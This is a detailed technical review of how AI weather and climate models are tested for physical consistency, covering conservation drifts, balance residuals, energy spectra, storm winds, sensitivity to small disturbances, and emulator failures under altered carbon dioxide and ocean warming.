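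Effective resolution also detects only missing energy, not excess energy. In tests by Garg and colleagues, FengWu, a model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had a perfect effective resolution on day 15 because its forecasts contained so much spurious energy that the ratio never fell below one half. But its score for matching the spectrum was 0.078 out of 1, and Garg and colleagues flag the perfect value as an artifact.

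### Geostrophic and hydrostatic residuals

Balance relations can expose a forecast in which each field looks realistic but the fields don't fit together. The geostrophic wind, which would exactly balance the pressure force, follows from the slope of the geopotential Φ:

u_g = −(1/fR) ∂Φ/∂φ

v_g = (1/(fR cos φ)) ∂Φ/∂λ

Here φ is latitude, λ is longitude, R is the Earth's radius, and f is the strength of the Coriolis effect. The residual is the RMSE between the predicted wind and the wind given by the formula. Kasteleyn and colleagues exclude the band within 10 degrees of the equator, where f is close to zero and the formula is no longer valid.

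The hydrostatic residual compares the thickness of the layer between 850 and 500 hPa with the thickness that its temperature implies:

ε_h = |(Φ₅₀₀ − Φ₈₅₀) − R_d T_v ln(850/500)|

R_d is the gas constant for dry air, and T_v is the layer's mean temperature, adjusted for moisture. A residual of 15 m²/s² corresponds to an error of about 0.1 degrees in temperature, or 1.5 metres in thickness.

For both relations, the reported number is the forecast's residual minus the reference's, and the ideal value is again zero. A ninth measure similarly compares how quickly temperature falls with height in the forecast and in the reference, using the distance between the two distributions in the tropics and in the middle latitudes of each hemisphere.

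A negative value means that the forecast is more balanced than the reference. This is not an improvement, since averaging over possible outcomes can also make a forecast more balanced. Kasteleyn and colleagues found that the learned models' hydrostatic residuals fell below ERA5's and attributed this to smoothing. Smoothing can't be the whole explanation, because NeuralGCM kept a realistic spectrum and Pangu-Weather did not, yet their excesses after ten days were similar (−11.9 and −12.3 m²/s²). NeuralGCM's equation solver assumes hydrostatic balance, which may account for its low residual.

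Measured balance also depends on the scale of the measurement. The geostrophic wind is calculated from differences in geopotential between neighbouring points, so small errors in those differences can change it substantially. At the latitude of the Netherlands, a one-metre error in the height difference between neighbouring points changes the geostrophic wind by 3 m/s on a 28 km grid and by 34 m/s on a 2.5 km grid. Pasquini and colleagues tested Bris, which has a 2.5 km grid, on Poly, a storm that hit the Netherlands in July 2023. Its raw wind fields were much further from geostrophic balance than those of a conventional model, but most of the difference disappeared when they averaged the fields over blocks of 13 × 13 points. They concluded that fine-scale noise had caused the difference.

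Near the storm's centre they found the opposite. There the air turns so tightly that the centrifugal force matters too, and the relevant relation is the gradient wind balance,

u²/r + fu = ∂Φ/∂r

where u is the wind around the centre and r the distance from it. They fitted a smooth surface to the geopotential first, which removed the noise. The departures in Bris then stayed mostly within 5 m/s, compared with up to 15 m/s in the conventional forecast and in the analysis, the best estimate of the actual weather. But Bris also made the strongest winds at least 10 m/s too weak. A forecaster who treated a low residual as a good one would have preferred it for the wrong reason.

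### False residuals from pressure levels

Most learned weather models represent the atmosphere with data interpolated to 13 or 37 pressure levels. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute ERA5's own hydrostatic residual mainly to this interpolation and to the blending in of observations, rather than to real imbalance.

In a perfectly balanced column that cools steadily with height, from 279 K at 850 hPa to 252 K at 500 hPa, the average of the two temperatures is 265.5 K, but the mean that belongs in the hydrostatic formula is 0.23 K lower. The simple average therefore gives a residual of 35 m²/s² where the true residual is zero, an error larger than most of the differences between models. Pasquini and colleagues used a formula that replaces the logarithm with the pressure difference divided by the mean pressure. Between 500 and 400 hPa, this makes the expected thickness about 0.4 percent too small.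 They did find that layers were slightly too thick on average, by similar amounts in Bris, the conventional forecast and the analysis. They suspected that the cause was either a simplification in the calculation or real upward motion in the storm.

Calculating mass between fixed pressure levels can also hide a violation. Sha and colleagues compute the mass of dry air from 1 to 1000 hPa without using the surface pressure. The total mass of air between two fixed pressures is the same in every forecast, so their dry-air total can change only if the humidity does. A model could add 1 hPa of air everywhere without changing this total. Their total for ERA5 is 5.18 × 10¹⁸ kg, one percent above the more accurate 5.13 × 10¹⁸ kg, because the calculation counts air where there are mountains. Kasteleyn and colleagues use the surface pressure and give zero weight to levels below the ground.

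Interpolating to a different horizontal grid is also a problem because it smooths the fields, which alters the spectrum. When a model's grid had one row fewer than ERA5's, Kasteleyn and colleagues dropped the extra row at the pole instead of interpolating.

### ERA5 as the reference

ERA5 does not close its own budgets. It runs a physics-based model for 12 hours at a time, then corrects the state toward observations. This correction can add or remove air, water and heat without any flux to account for the change. *FlowCast-ODE* reports that its forecast errors jumped at the boundaries between these 12-hour windows, and that ERA5's energy had matching jumps. A smooth forecast may therefore disagree with ERA5 at these times because ERA5 is discontinuous.

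Sha and colleagues calculated that ERA5's water residual is on the order of 10⁹ kg per second, or about 0.2 mm a day over the globe. Its energy residual over a six-hour step is on the order of 10¹⁶ watts, or 20 watts per square metre. FuXi's residuals were about as large after training on ERA5. But ERA5's changes in water and energy averaged out to nearly zero over time, while FuXi's did not, so a model can match the size of ERA5's residuals and still drift.

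ERA5's quality also changes over the years. *Consistency and Homogeneity of Atmospheric Energy, Moisture, and Mass Budgets in ERA5* (2021) reports that ERA5's budgets are better than its predecessor's, but that precipitation, evaporation and the energy carried from ocean to land show artificial shifts, especially in the late 1990s. According to ECMWF, the energy and moisture flows in the ERA5 archive contain numerical noise and are calculated from winds that are inconsistent with the mass of the air. ECMWF distributes a separate dataset with adjusted winds. Anyone who checks a regional budget with the archived flows can mistake these errors for errors in the model being tested.

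The choice of reference can also reverse a ranking. Kasteleyn and colleagues repeated their evaluation with ECMWF's operational analysis as the reference, which contains more small-scale energy than ERA5. The table shows the spectral residual after ten days (lower is better).

| Forecast | Against ERA5 | Against ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| NeuralGCM | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| GraphCast | 2.37 | 2.97 |
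| FuXi | 2.55 | 2.78 |

NeuralGCM beats the IFS when scored against ERA5 but loses when scored against ECMWF's analysis, and GraphCast and FuXi also change places. Each kind of model does better against its own source data. The IFS starts from ECMWF's analysis, while the learned models were trained on ERA5 and reproduce its smoother winds. The ten-day drifts in mass, water and energy hardly changed between the two references, so they are safer for comparing models.

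The archive has neither surface pressure for NeuralGCM nor the sea-level pressure from which it could be estimated, so Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's surface pressure instead. The dry-air mass they report for NeuralGCM is therefore ERA5's total air mass minus NeuralGCM's water. Its drift of −0.0001 percent a day is the best in the comparison, but it contains almost no information about whether NeuralGCM conserves air.

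Kasteleyn and colleagues acknowledge that substituting the reference's surface pressure is imperfect. When they tested the substitution on the IFS, the ten-day drift changed only from 0.0003 to 0.0002 percent a day. But the IFS barely drifts, so this test can't show what the substitution would hide in a model that does. The energy total has the same weakness, because it is nearly proportional to the mass of the air. They treated FuXi, whose archived forecasts lack humidity, more fairly by leaving it out of the mass and energy tests and by ignoring moisture in both FuXi and ERA5 for the hydrostatic residual.

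### Composite scores and separate measures

With so many measures, it is tempting to combine them. Garg and colleagues average four into a Physical Consistency Score:

PCS = ¼ Σ max(0, 1 − R_i/R_i,max)

Each R_i measures one of four imbalances, and R_i,max is a level regarded as severe. The first two measure departures from geostrophic and hydrostatic balance. The third, non-divergence, compares how much the wind spreads apart with how much it rotates, since large-scale winds mostly rotate. The fourth, thermal wind balance, relates the change of wind with height to horizontal differences in temperature.

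ERA5 scores only about 0.55. Garg and colleagues say that a score well above this would indicate overly constrained dynamics rather than better physics, but they include the score in an overall rating of the models that always treats higher as better. FengWu has the highest score on day 5, at 0.667. If the ten models were ranked by how close they are to ERA5's score, FengWu would come last and FuXi, at 0.541, first. Neither ranking identifies a sound model, because on a separate test of whether kinetic energy stays stable, FengWu scores 0.012 out of 1 and FuXi 0.020.

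That is possible because none of the four parts tests a conservation law. The parts also overlap, since thermal wind balance follows mathematically from the geostrophic and hydrostatic relations. Every model gets about 0.9 for hydrostatic balance, which raises all the averages without helping to distinguish the models. The average can also hide a failure. The ensemble version of AIFS scores about 0.11 for non-divergence on day 5, but its average across the four parts is 0.47. Garg and colleagues defend the equal weights by showing that their overall rating barely changes under other weightings, but they varied the weights of the rating's six components, not those of the four balances within this one. They publish the four parts alongside the average, and the parts are more useful.

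Kasteleyn and colleagues keep their nine measures separate, so no model wins overall, but readers can see when a model conserves mass and loses small eddies, and decide which matters for their task. The study also checked whether the measures duplicate the usual accuracy scores. Across Pangu-Weather's daily forecasts for 2020, RMSE explained at most 21 percent of the variation in any of the eight measures tested, and usually less than 10 percent. So Pangu-Weather's less accurate forecasts are not reliably its less physical ones, though accuracy and consistency may still be related across models.

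All of these measures can find only violations that someone thought to write down. In *A Turing test for physicality in AI weather models*, Engelke, Gnecco and colleagues (2026) propose a test that needs no physical formula. They give the same state to several trained weather models and measure how much the predictions differ, assuming that predictions will be similar for familiar, physical states and different for impossible ones. Conformal inference, a statistical method, turns this difference into a test with a guarantee that holds even with a limited number of samples. On the Lorenz system, a standard three-equation example of chaos, the test identified states that the system never visits. Real weather models may be harder to test, because most were trained on ERA5 and share many errors, and an error shared by every model would not make their predictions differ. In Garg and colleagues'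 comparison, about half or more of the error variance was common to all ten models.

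## What do physical checks of AI weather models find?

Over ten days, learned weather models gain or lose some air, water and energy, but not enough to spoil a forecast. In at least one of them, total energy drifts less than in ECMWF's conventional model. Errors in the wind are more serious. Older models blur small weather systems, several newer ones add noise at small scales, and in many forecast storms the strongest winds are too weak or too far from the centre.

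### Drifts in air, water and energy

The most direct evidence on conservation comes from Kasteleyn and colleagues, who compared learned models with HRES, the IFS's single high-resolution forecast, using a ten-day forecast for each day of 2020. The table shows the drift over the full ten days, in percent per day. The figures for water and energy are relative to ERA5.

| Model | Dry air | Water | Energy |
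|---|---|---|---|
| IFS (HRES) | +0.0003 | −0.101 | −0.0101 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.270 | −0.0175 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.185 | −0.0023 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.018 | +0.0029 |

GraphCast loses enough dry air in ten days to lower the average surface pressure by 0.3 hPa, while Pangu-Weather gains enough to raise it by about 0.2 hPa. The RMSE of a ten-day pressure forecast is 5 hPa or more, so correcting either drift would reduce the RMSE by less than 0.2 percent. NeuralGCM seems to conserve air almost perfectly, but its figure is calculated using ERA5's surface pressure, so it is not evidence about the model.

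The water drifts are larger. Over ten days, Pangu-Weather loses 2.7 percent of the atmosphere's vapour relative to ERA5, and GraphCast gains 1.8 percent. Pangu-Weather's loss equals 0.65 mm of rain over the whole globe, while about 30 mm falls in that time. The loss would noticeably change a rain forecast only if most of it came from a few places, and a global total can't show whether it did.

The IFS loses energy more than four times as fast as GraphCast, at about 3 watts per square metre compared with 0.7. GraphCast's figure is low partly because its errors cancel. The latent heat in its extra vapour would by itself raise total energy by about 0.004 percent a day, while the missing air lowers it by about 0.003 percent. With both effects removed, the air in GraphCast's forecasts cools by roughly 0.1 degrees in ten days relative to ERA5. The same calculation gives about 0.2 degrees for the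 IFS and 0.35 for Pangu-Weather. All three are small compared with the usual error of a ten-day temperature forecast for one place.

### Blurred winds

GraphCast's effective resolution, the shortest wavelength at which its forecasts keep at least half of ERA5's kinetic energy, worsens from 320 km after 12 hours to 870 km after five days and 1,127 km after ten. By day ten, the forecasts have lost most of the wind energy in patterns whose highs and lows are less than about 560 km across, half the effective resolution. The exact ten-day figure is uncertain because a sensitivity test in the same paper gives 1,251 km for the same settings. GraphCast keeps more detail lower in the atmosphere, at 850 hPa, but its effective resolution there still worsens from 183 to 817 km.

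Pangu-Weather's effective resolution worsens only from 269 to 505 km. Its developers trained it on single time steps, whereas GraphCast's training included three-day rollouts. The difference between the two models fits Subich and colleagues' finding that longer training rollouts increase smoothing. The effective resolutions of the IFS and NeuralGCM stay at the limits of their grids for all ten days.

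Garg and colleagues ran ten learned models from 30 start dates. In most of the models trained on squared error, global kinetic energy fell by 5 to 15 percent over 15 days.

Blurring costs little in accuracy, but it matters to anyone who needs to know how strong the wind could get.

### Mismatched wind and pressure in FuXi

After ten days, the mismatch between the forecast wind and the geostrophic wind is larger than in ERA5 by 0.2 m/s for the IFS, 1.8 m/s for Pangu-Weather and 2.1 m/s for GraphCast. For FuXi, it is already 4.9 m/s larger than in ERA5 after 12 hours, and this difference grows to 16.7 m/s after five days and 28.8 m/s after ten.

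FuXi's excess of 28.8 m/s is larger than a typical wind, but it could come from noise in the forecast heights of pressure surfaces rather than equally large errors in the winds. Kasteleyn and colleagues also found too much energy at the smallest scales in FuXi's forecasts and suggest that it may be noise from one grid point to the next. The geostrophic formula amplifies such noise so much that, on a quarter-degree grid, random height errors of about five metres would be enough to produce the whole excess.

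Errors of five metres hardly change an accuracy score. Garg and colleagues ranked ten models by RMSE for the height of the 500 hPa surface, and FuXi was in the top three at most lead times, with AIFS and FengWu. By day ten, the models' typical errors between the tropics and the polar regions were 70 to 100 metres, and five metres of random noise would increase those errors by about 0.2 percent. A forecaster can therefore use FuXi's map of highs and lows, but shouldn't calculate winds or vertical motion from it.

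FuXi and FengWu score near zero for the stability of their kinetic energy, which under Garg and colleagues' formula means that the total roughly halves or doubles over the forecast. The score doesn't show whether the energy rises or falls, and the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Garg and colleagues describe both models as losing energy, but elsewhere they say FengWu's spectrum contains too much.

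### Noise in newer ensemble models

The learned models in the 2020 comparison all date from 2024 or earlier. Many newer ones produce ensembles whose members keep their small-scale energy. Researchers have mostly checked the winds in these models, so there is less evidence that they conserve air, water and energy. One exception is MOSAIC, whose ten-day drift in pressure is under a third of GraphCast's, though the two drifts were measured slightly differently.

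GenCast, Google DeepMind's diffusion model, has been examined most closely. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* summarises a study of its forecasts from throughout 2021, led by Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon of the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology. At large scales, the differences between ensemble members grew much as they would in the real atmosphere. At scales below about 400 km, kinetic energy rose as the forecast went on, whereas in ECMWF's conventional forecasts it fell. GenCast's spectrum also flattened at these scales, like that of random noise.

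A second test supported this interpretation. Any horizontal wind field can be split into a rotational part, in which air circulates, and a divergent part, in which it spreads out or flows together. The two parts have equal energy in random noise. In GenCast's forecasts, their energies also became equal at scales where they differ in the real atmosphere. The researchers saw the same flat spectrum in four versions of GenCast and in AIFS-ENS, the ensemble version of AIFS.

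Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared GenCast, version 1.0 of AIFS-ENS, NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 and an ensemble version of NeuralGCM. They analysed 50 members of each ensemble over five days, along with ECMWF's conventional ensemble. GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3, which have no equation solver, had about the right amount of energy at each scale. NeuralGCM, which has one, had too little energy at wavelengths below about 570 km.

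The models differed more in how the energy changed over time. After four and a half days, the conventional ensemble and NeuralGCM had less small-scale energy than at the start, while GenCast and AIFS-ENS had more. In FourCastNet 3, the small-scale energy hardly changed, apart from an artificial peak near 400 km.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the purely learned models fail to reproduce the transfer of energy from small scales to large ones. Their measurements don't establish this, because they cover how much energy each scale gained or lost but not where it went. The article on the GenCast study attributes the same decline in conventional forecasts to dissipation. The comparison also covers only one start date, 26 June 2021, and the ensembles began from different data. ECMWF's starting states contained added perturbations, some of which may have died away. The build-up of small-scale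 energy in GenCast is better established, because it appeared in a full year of forecasts in the other study.

The likely source is the random noise that these models use to make their ensemble members differ. GenCast and AIFS-ENS draw it independently at each point, while FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM use noise that varies smoothly in space and time. Garg and colleagues also attribute AIFS-ENS's poor score on non-divergence to the noise. But the four models also differ in their loss functions and architectures, so someone would have to retrain one model with the other kind of noise to isolate the cause.

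Garg and colleagues explain that each field can look right by itself while the relations between wind, pressure and temperature deteriorate. Atlas, a diffusion model that NVIDIA introduced in 2026, keeps the right energy at each scale, but its combined score for four balance relations falls to about 0.40 by day 15, compared with 0.55 for ERA5.

So far, there is little sign that the noise makes ordinary forecasts worse. *GenCast* (2023) reports that its model forecast regional wind power better than ECMWF's ensemble did, with statistically significant differences up to seven days ahead for every size of region. The noise matters more in calculations that depend on sharp changes in the wind. In maps of how quickly kinetic energy changes from place to place, the edges of the jet stream are clear in ERA5 and in conventional forecasts, but noise obscures them in GenCast's.

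### The winds in storms

Forecasts from the regional model Bris are both blurred and noisy. Pasquini and colleagues compared its forecasts of the storm Poly with those of MEPS, a conventional model that runs on the same 2.5 km grid. In the six-hour forecast for the storm's peak on the morning of 5 July 2023, Bris placed the centre 17 km from its position in the analysis, and MEPS placed it 14 km away. Bris had the lower RMSE for wind near the ground and at 500 hPa.

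But its strongest wind near the ground was 23.5 m/s, compared with 26.1 in MEPS and 26.4 in the analysis. In the forecast made 30 hours ahead, the strongest winds at 850 hPa were at least 10 m/s too weak. The Dutch weather service issued a red alert for Poly, and an error of that size could affect such a decision at lead times well under ten days.

Bris's winds had too little energy at wavelengths between 30 and 300 km and too much below 20 km. This small-scale noise grew with lead time and altitude, and it disrupted the link between horizontal and vertical motion. In MEPS and the analysis, places where the wind spread apart coincided with the vertical motion needed to replace the air. In Bris, this relation was moderate for large features and disappeared for small ones. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that researchers can't use Bris's output to study how physical processes in the storm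 developed.

The researchers could not identify the cause of the noise. Bris learned from 43 years of global data on a coarse grid but only 3.3 years of data on the fine one, and its training gave little weight to the upper atmosphere, where the noise is worst. A newer, probabilistic version, trained with a loss that includes the spectrum, has a more realistic fine structure, which suggests the noise is not inherent in regional models. Poly is only one storm, although the mismatch between wind and pressure was similar at all four times they examined.

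Weng and Gori (2025), in *Climatological benchmarking of AI-generated tropical cyclones*, tested Pangu-Weather and Aurora on tropical cyclones in the North Atlantic and western Pacific between 2020 and 2025. The sample contained roughly 200 storms from outside the models' training periods, according to Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*. Both models reproduced the storms' tracks, forward speeds and outer sizes well. Aurora also came close to ERA5's distribution of intensities, while Pangu-Weather had larger errors for the strongest storms.

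The storms' inner structure was less realistic. Both models put the strongest winds too far from the centre, especially in extreme storms. Their storms were also less likely than ERA5's to satisfy gradient wind balance, which relates the wind around a storm to the pressure gradient. The departures were largest near the centre. Damage and storm surge depend on the wind structure as well as the track, so these errors can make a forecast less useful even when it puts the storm in the right place.

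ERA5 underestimates the peak intensity of tropical cyclones, so a model could match it and still make the strongest storms too weak.

A model can violate gradient wind balance and still have some skill at forecasting strong storms. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024) reports tests of several versions of FourCastNet, an earlier NVIDIA model. The training data for one version excluded all storms of Category 3 or above, while the data for others excluded only those in a single ocean basin. The versions were about equally accurate for global weather. The version trained without any strong storms could not forecast Category 5 storms, while the others had some skill even in the basin where their training data had no strong storms. None of the versions satisfied gradient wind balance, so the imbalance doesn't explain why one failed and the others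 partly succeeded.

Newer models have improved on some of these weaknesses. WeatherNext Cyclones learned from historical cyclone records as well as global weather data. Its forecasts of track, intensity and the extent of strong winds are as accurate as those that leading operational models make a day or more closer to the event, according to the abstract reprinted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*. This accuracy doesn't establish physical consistency, because a model can correctly predict how far the strong winds extend without producing a pressure field that matches them.

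### How models respond to disturbances

Early studies disagreed about whether learned models had picked up any atmospheric dynamics. In *On some limitations of current machine learning weather prediction models* (2024), Massimo Bonavita of ECMWF argued that the models' forecasts lacked realistic small-scale features and the physical consistency of conventional forecasts. In *Dynamical tests of a deep learning weather prediction model* (2024), Hakim and Masanam gave Pangu-Weather idealised disturbances unlike its training data, such as a steady source of heat in the tropics, and found that it responded realistically.

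Later work supports part of each position. The 2020 comparison confirms that the older models lose small-scale energy, but it shows only a modest mismatch between wind and pressure in Pangu-Weather and GraphCast. The newer ensemble models largely avoid the energy loss, though in some of them part of the small-scale energy is noise.

Pangu-Weather did much worse with very small disturbances. In a conventional model, tiny changes to the starting state grow very quickly at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather. Selz and Craig, in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023), found that Pangu-Weather completely failed to reproduce this butterfly effect.

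A follow-up study, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), tested more models with disturbances a thousandth the size of the usual uncertainty in a forecast's starting state. In ICON, a conventional model, the energy of the differences between forecasts grew by about five orders of magnitude in 12 hours on a 2.5 km grid, mainly where rain was falling. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, the differences grew slowly from the start.

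GraphCast, GenCast, NeuralGCM and a version of FourCastNet showed some rapid growth of tiny disturbances, but it was unconnected with rain. In NeuralGCM and FourCastNet, the rapid growth disappeared when the researchers ran the models on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. Selz and Craig attribute it to numerical noise, probably from the lower precision the models use on graphics chips. The later study therefore revises the earlier one only narrowly, because some learned models do respond quickly to tiny disturbances, but for an unphysical reason.

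It also changes the explanation. Selz and Craig had suspected that blurring might be the cause, but ICON reproduced the effect at least roughly on an 80 km grid, where its forecasts were about as smooth as those of most learned models, and GenCast did no better despite its sharper forecasts. The researchers now think the training data are responsible. Each state in ERA5 or ECMWF's analyses differs from the real atmosphere by far more than the disturbances in the experiment, so the data contain little information about the effects of such small differences. This can also explain why Pangu-Weather passed Hakim and Masanam's tests, which used much larger disturbances.

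As the starting error shrank, the forecast horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days in ICON but kept growing in Pangu-Weather and Aurora. A scientist who used either AI model to study predictability would wrongly conclude that better observations could extend weather forecasts indefinitely.

This probably makes no difference to a ten-day forecast today. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect becomes dominant only once the uncertainty in the starting state falls to about a tenth of its present size. After the first two days, differences grew at similar rates in the learned models and in ICON. Chen and colleagues, whose ensembles had uncertainties of realistic size, likewise found that large-scale differences grew about as fast in the learned models as in ECMWF's ensemble. Selz and Craig mention two possible exceptions, heavy thunderstorms over a continent and tropical cyclones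 that turn into mid-latitude storms. In both cases, small-scale errors may spread quickly enough to spoil forecasts far downstream.

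## What happens when a climate emulator is pushed outside its training data?

A weather forecast starts from an atmosphere much like those in the training data, but climate scientists often need to simulate conditions that nobody has observed, such as an atmosphere with four times today's carbon dioxide. Some emulators produce an implausible climate under such conditions. At least one has heated its atmosphere with energy that had no source, even though it conserved air and water exactly.

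### A sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide

The emulator was ACE2-SOM. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, joined the second version of the AI2 Climate Emulator to a slab ocean, a simple physics-based model that treats the upper ocean as one well-mixed layer of water. The layer's temperature T follows

ρch dT/dt = F + Q

where ρ, c and h are the density, heat capacity and depth of the water, F is the net energy entering through the surface, and Q is a fixed estimate of the heat that currents bring. The emulator predicts F for each six-hour step, the equation updates T, and the new ocean temperature becomes an input for the next step.

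The training data came from SHiELD, a physics-based model from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), coupled to the same kind of ocean. The researchers let SHiELD's climate settle at one, two and four times the carbon dioxide level of 1997, and took 40 years of training data from each climate. The emulator's design kept the global mass of dry air constant and closed the atmosphere's moisture budget exactly, but it did not enforce conservation of energy.

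ACE2-SOM did well at three times the 1997 level of carbon dioxide, which was not in its training data. Five ten-year runs showed no drift. Depending on the variable, the errors in its average climate were 54 to 96 percent smaller than those of a version of SHiELD with a coarser, 400 km grid. It also reproduced the pattern of warming relative to the present-day climate and the increase in extreme rainfall.

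The researchers then started from the settled present-day climate and abruptly quadrupled the carbon dioxide. In SHiELD, the atmosphere and ocean warmed together over several years. In ACE2-SOM, the ocean warmed at about the right pace, but the air temperature and humidity shifted almost immediately to their values in the settled climate with four times the carbon dioxide.

Heating the whole atmosphere by one degree takes about 10 million joules per square metre. Air also normally holds about 7 percent more vapour for each degree of warming, which adds about 4 million joules of latent heat per square metre. To warm by one degree within a month, the atmosphere would therefore have to gain 5 to 6 watts per square metre more than it loses.

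Clark and colleagues tested whether the emulator's own fluxes supplied this energy. Like Sha and colleagues, they compared the change in the air's stored energy with the net energy entering at the top of the atmosphere minus the net energy passing into the surface. Over the first two months after the quadrupling, the two quantities roughly matched in both versions of SHiELD, but in ACE2-SOM the air heated and moistened rapidly without an equivalent inflow of energy.

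The run eventually reached the correct climate, so a score based only on its last few years would have missed the violation.

### Offsetting errors behind a plausible ocean

The ocean in ACE2-SOM warmed realistically because several errors cancelled. The net energy entering it is

F = L↓ − L↑ + S↓ − S↑ − H − E

where L is infrared radiation, S is sunlight, the arrows show whether the radiation travels down or up, H is the heat that passes directly into the air, and E is the heat that evaporation removes. Too much infrared came down, as one would expect from air that had warmed too soon. But the ocean also emitted too much infrared, too little sunlight arrived, and evaporation removed too much heat. The total stayed close to SHiELD's.

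The error in the ocean's emission is the hardest to explain physically, because the infrared that a surface emits depends on its temperature. At about 294 K, one degree of warming adds 5.8 watts per square metre. ACE2-SOM's excess of 5 to 10 watts would require an ocean 0.9 to 1.7 degrees too warm, but its temperature error was never that large.

Clark and colleagues suspected that the predicted emission depended on carbon dioxide. They gave the emulator, ACE2-SOM, identical states with different carbon dioxide levels and compared six radiation fluxes. Only two should change, since more carbon dioxide lets less infrared escape to space and sends more down to the surface. ACE2-SOM approximately reproduced both effects but missed their logarithmic dependence on carbon dioxide concentration.

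But three fluxes that should have stayed constant also changed: the infrared emitted by the surface, the sunlight reaching the surface, and the sunlight reflected from it. The sixth flux, sunlight reflected to space, hardly changed. Clark and colleagues attribute this to chance, because that flux did change in copies of the emulator trained from different random starting weights.

### Inputs that change together

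In ACE2-SOM's training data, more carbon dioxide always came with a warmer ocean. Let C be the number of times carbon dioxide has doubled, and suppose that each doubling eventually warms the ocean by s degrees, so that T = T₀ + sC in every settled climate. The correct rule for the ocean's emission U is approximately

U = U₀ + 5.8(T − T₀)

But in the training climates, the following rule gives the same answers for any value of w:

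U = U₀ + 5.8[w(T − T₀) + (1 − w)sC]

The correct rule has w = 1. A smaller w makes the emission depend partly on carbon dioxide without raising the training error. The rules differ only when carbon dioxide changes before the ocean does. If s is 2 degrees and w is 0.75, suddenly quadrupling carbon dioxide raises the predicted emission by 5.8 watts per square metre before the ocean warms. The error in ACE2-SOM is about the same size.

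A real network's training data contains more evidence than this, because weather and the seasons change temperatures while carbon dioxide stays the same. But ACE2-SOM's training data contained no examples of a settled present-day ocean under four times the carbon dioxide, so training did little to penalize a false dependence on the gas.

The same problem appeared when carbon dioxide rose gradually, by 2 percent a year for 70 years. ACE2-SOM followed the warming near the surface and the change in rainfall, but its stratosphere changed in sudden jumps. In the training data, the stratosphere happened to be slightly moister with carbon dioxide at twice its 1997 level than at one or four times that level. Clark and colleagues think the network learned to associate each range of carbon dioxide with a typical stratosphere, instead of learning how the stratosphere changes over six hours. This would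 also explain why the whole atmosphere jumped after the sudden quadrupling.

Training instead on the simulation with gradually rising carbon dioxide made the jumps in the stratosphere rarer but did not fix the response to a sudden quadrupling. Temperature and carbon dioxide rise together in that simulation too, so the extra variety didn't separate their effects.

*Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning* (2026) suggests that similar behaviour in its emulator, which moves toward the settled climate for the current carbon dioxide level, may come from the energy score, a loss function for probabilistic predictions. That can't be the whole explanation, since ACE2-SOM was not trained on an energy score. The evidence for correlated inputs is stronger, because Clark, Arcomano and colleagues largely repaired the failure by using training data in which the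 two inputs varied independently (*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, 2026).

### Uniformly warmer oceans

SHiELD can generate training data for any climate its operators choose, but ERA5 covers only the recent past. The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) tested eight emulators trained on ERA5, from six groups, and *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Nearly all the emulators were trained only on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2014. Each then simulated the atmosphere up to 2024, using observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice.

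The organisers did not allow carbon dioxide as an input because it rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and memorise when particular events happened, such as a major El Niño.

Most of the models came closer to ERA5's average climate than GFDL-CM4, a conventional NOAA model that was not tuned to ERA5. The organisers also requested simulations with the whole ocean surface 2 or 4 degrees warmer. No observations exist to check the results against, but in physics-based models, land consistently warms more than the ocean, largely because the air over land is drier. The table shows how the tested models responded, except for the coarser version of NeuralGCM.

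| Model | Response of air temperature to a warmer ocean | Ocean temperatures supplied over land |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Close to CM4, with extra warming over land | Merged with land values |
| DLESyM | Close to CM4, with extra warming over land | Interpolated from the ocean, and also raised |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | General warming, with no extra warming over land | Constant, not raised |
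| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land | Merged with land values |
| cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land | Constant, not raised |

The models need an ocean temperature even at points on land, and the last column shows how each one gets it. The method alone doesn't explain the results, because NeuralGCM-HRD and ACE2.1-ERA5 both merge ocean and land values but responded very differently. It may have helped DLESyM, whose inputs over land also became warmer.

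*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much five of the AIMIP models disagreed. In the historical simulations, the variance between the models' monthly temperatures over land was a third of that among physics-based models. This variance roughly doubled when the ocean was 2 degrees warmer, so close agreement about the past is weak evidence of close agreement in a warmer world. The size of the increase depended heavily on which models were included.

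Land cooling is an implausible response, but it doesn't show that a model has broken a conservation law. The ocean temperature is prescribed in these experiments, so the ocean can supply or absorb any amount of heat without changing temperature, and a model could cool the land and still conserve energy. AIMIP's standard output isn't enough to check whether it does, because it includes neither radiation nor evaporation.

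Zhang and Merlis (2025) examined radiation in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*. They warmed the ocean by 2 degrees in ACE2-ERA5, NeuralGCM and cBottle, and compared the results with those from AM4, the atmospheric component of CM4. NVIDIA's cBottle is a diffusion model that generates each snapshot of the atmosphere from the ocean temperature and the date, without using the previous snapshot.

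A warmer planet should lose more energy to space, which limits the warming. When Zhang and Merlis warmed the ocean uniformly in cBottle, outgoing infrared increased, but absorbed sunlight increased more. If the ocean had been free to respond, it would have kept warming without limit. This is another wrong response that need not violate energy conservation, because the surplus could pass into the ocean. When they warmed only patches of the ocean, as El Niño does, cBottle's response was stable. They conclude that uniform warming was too far from its training data.

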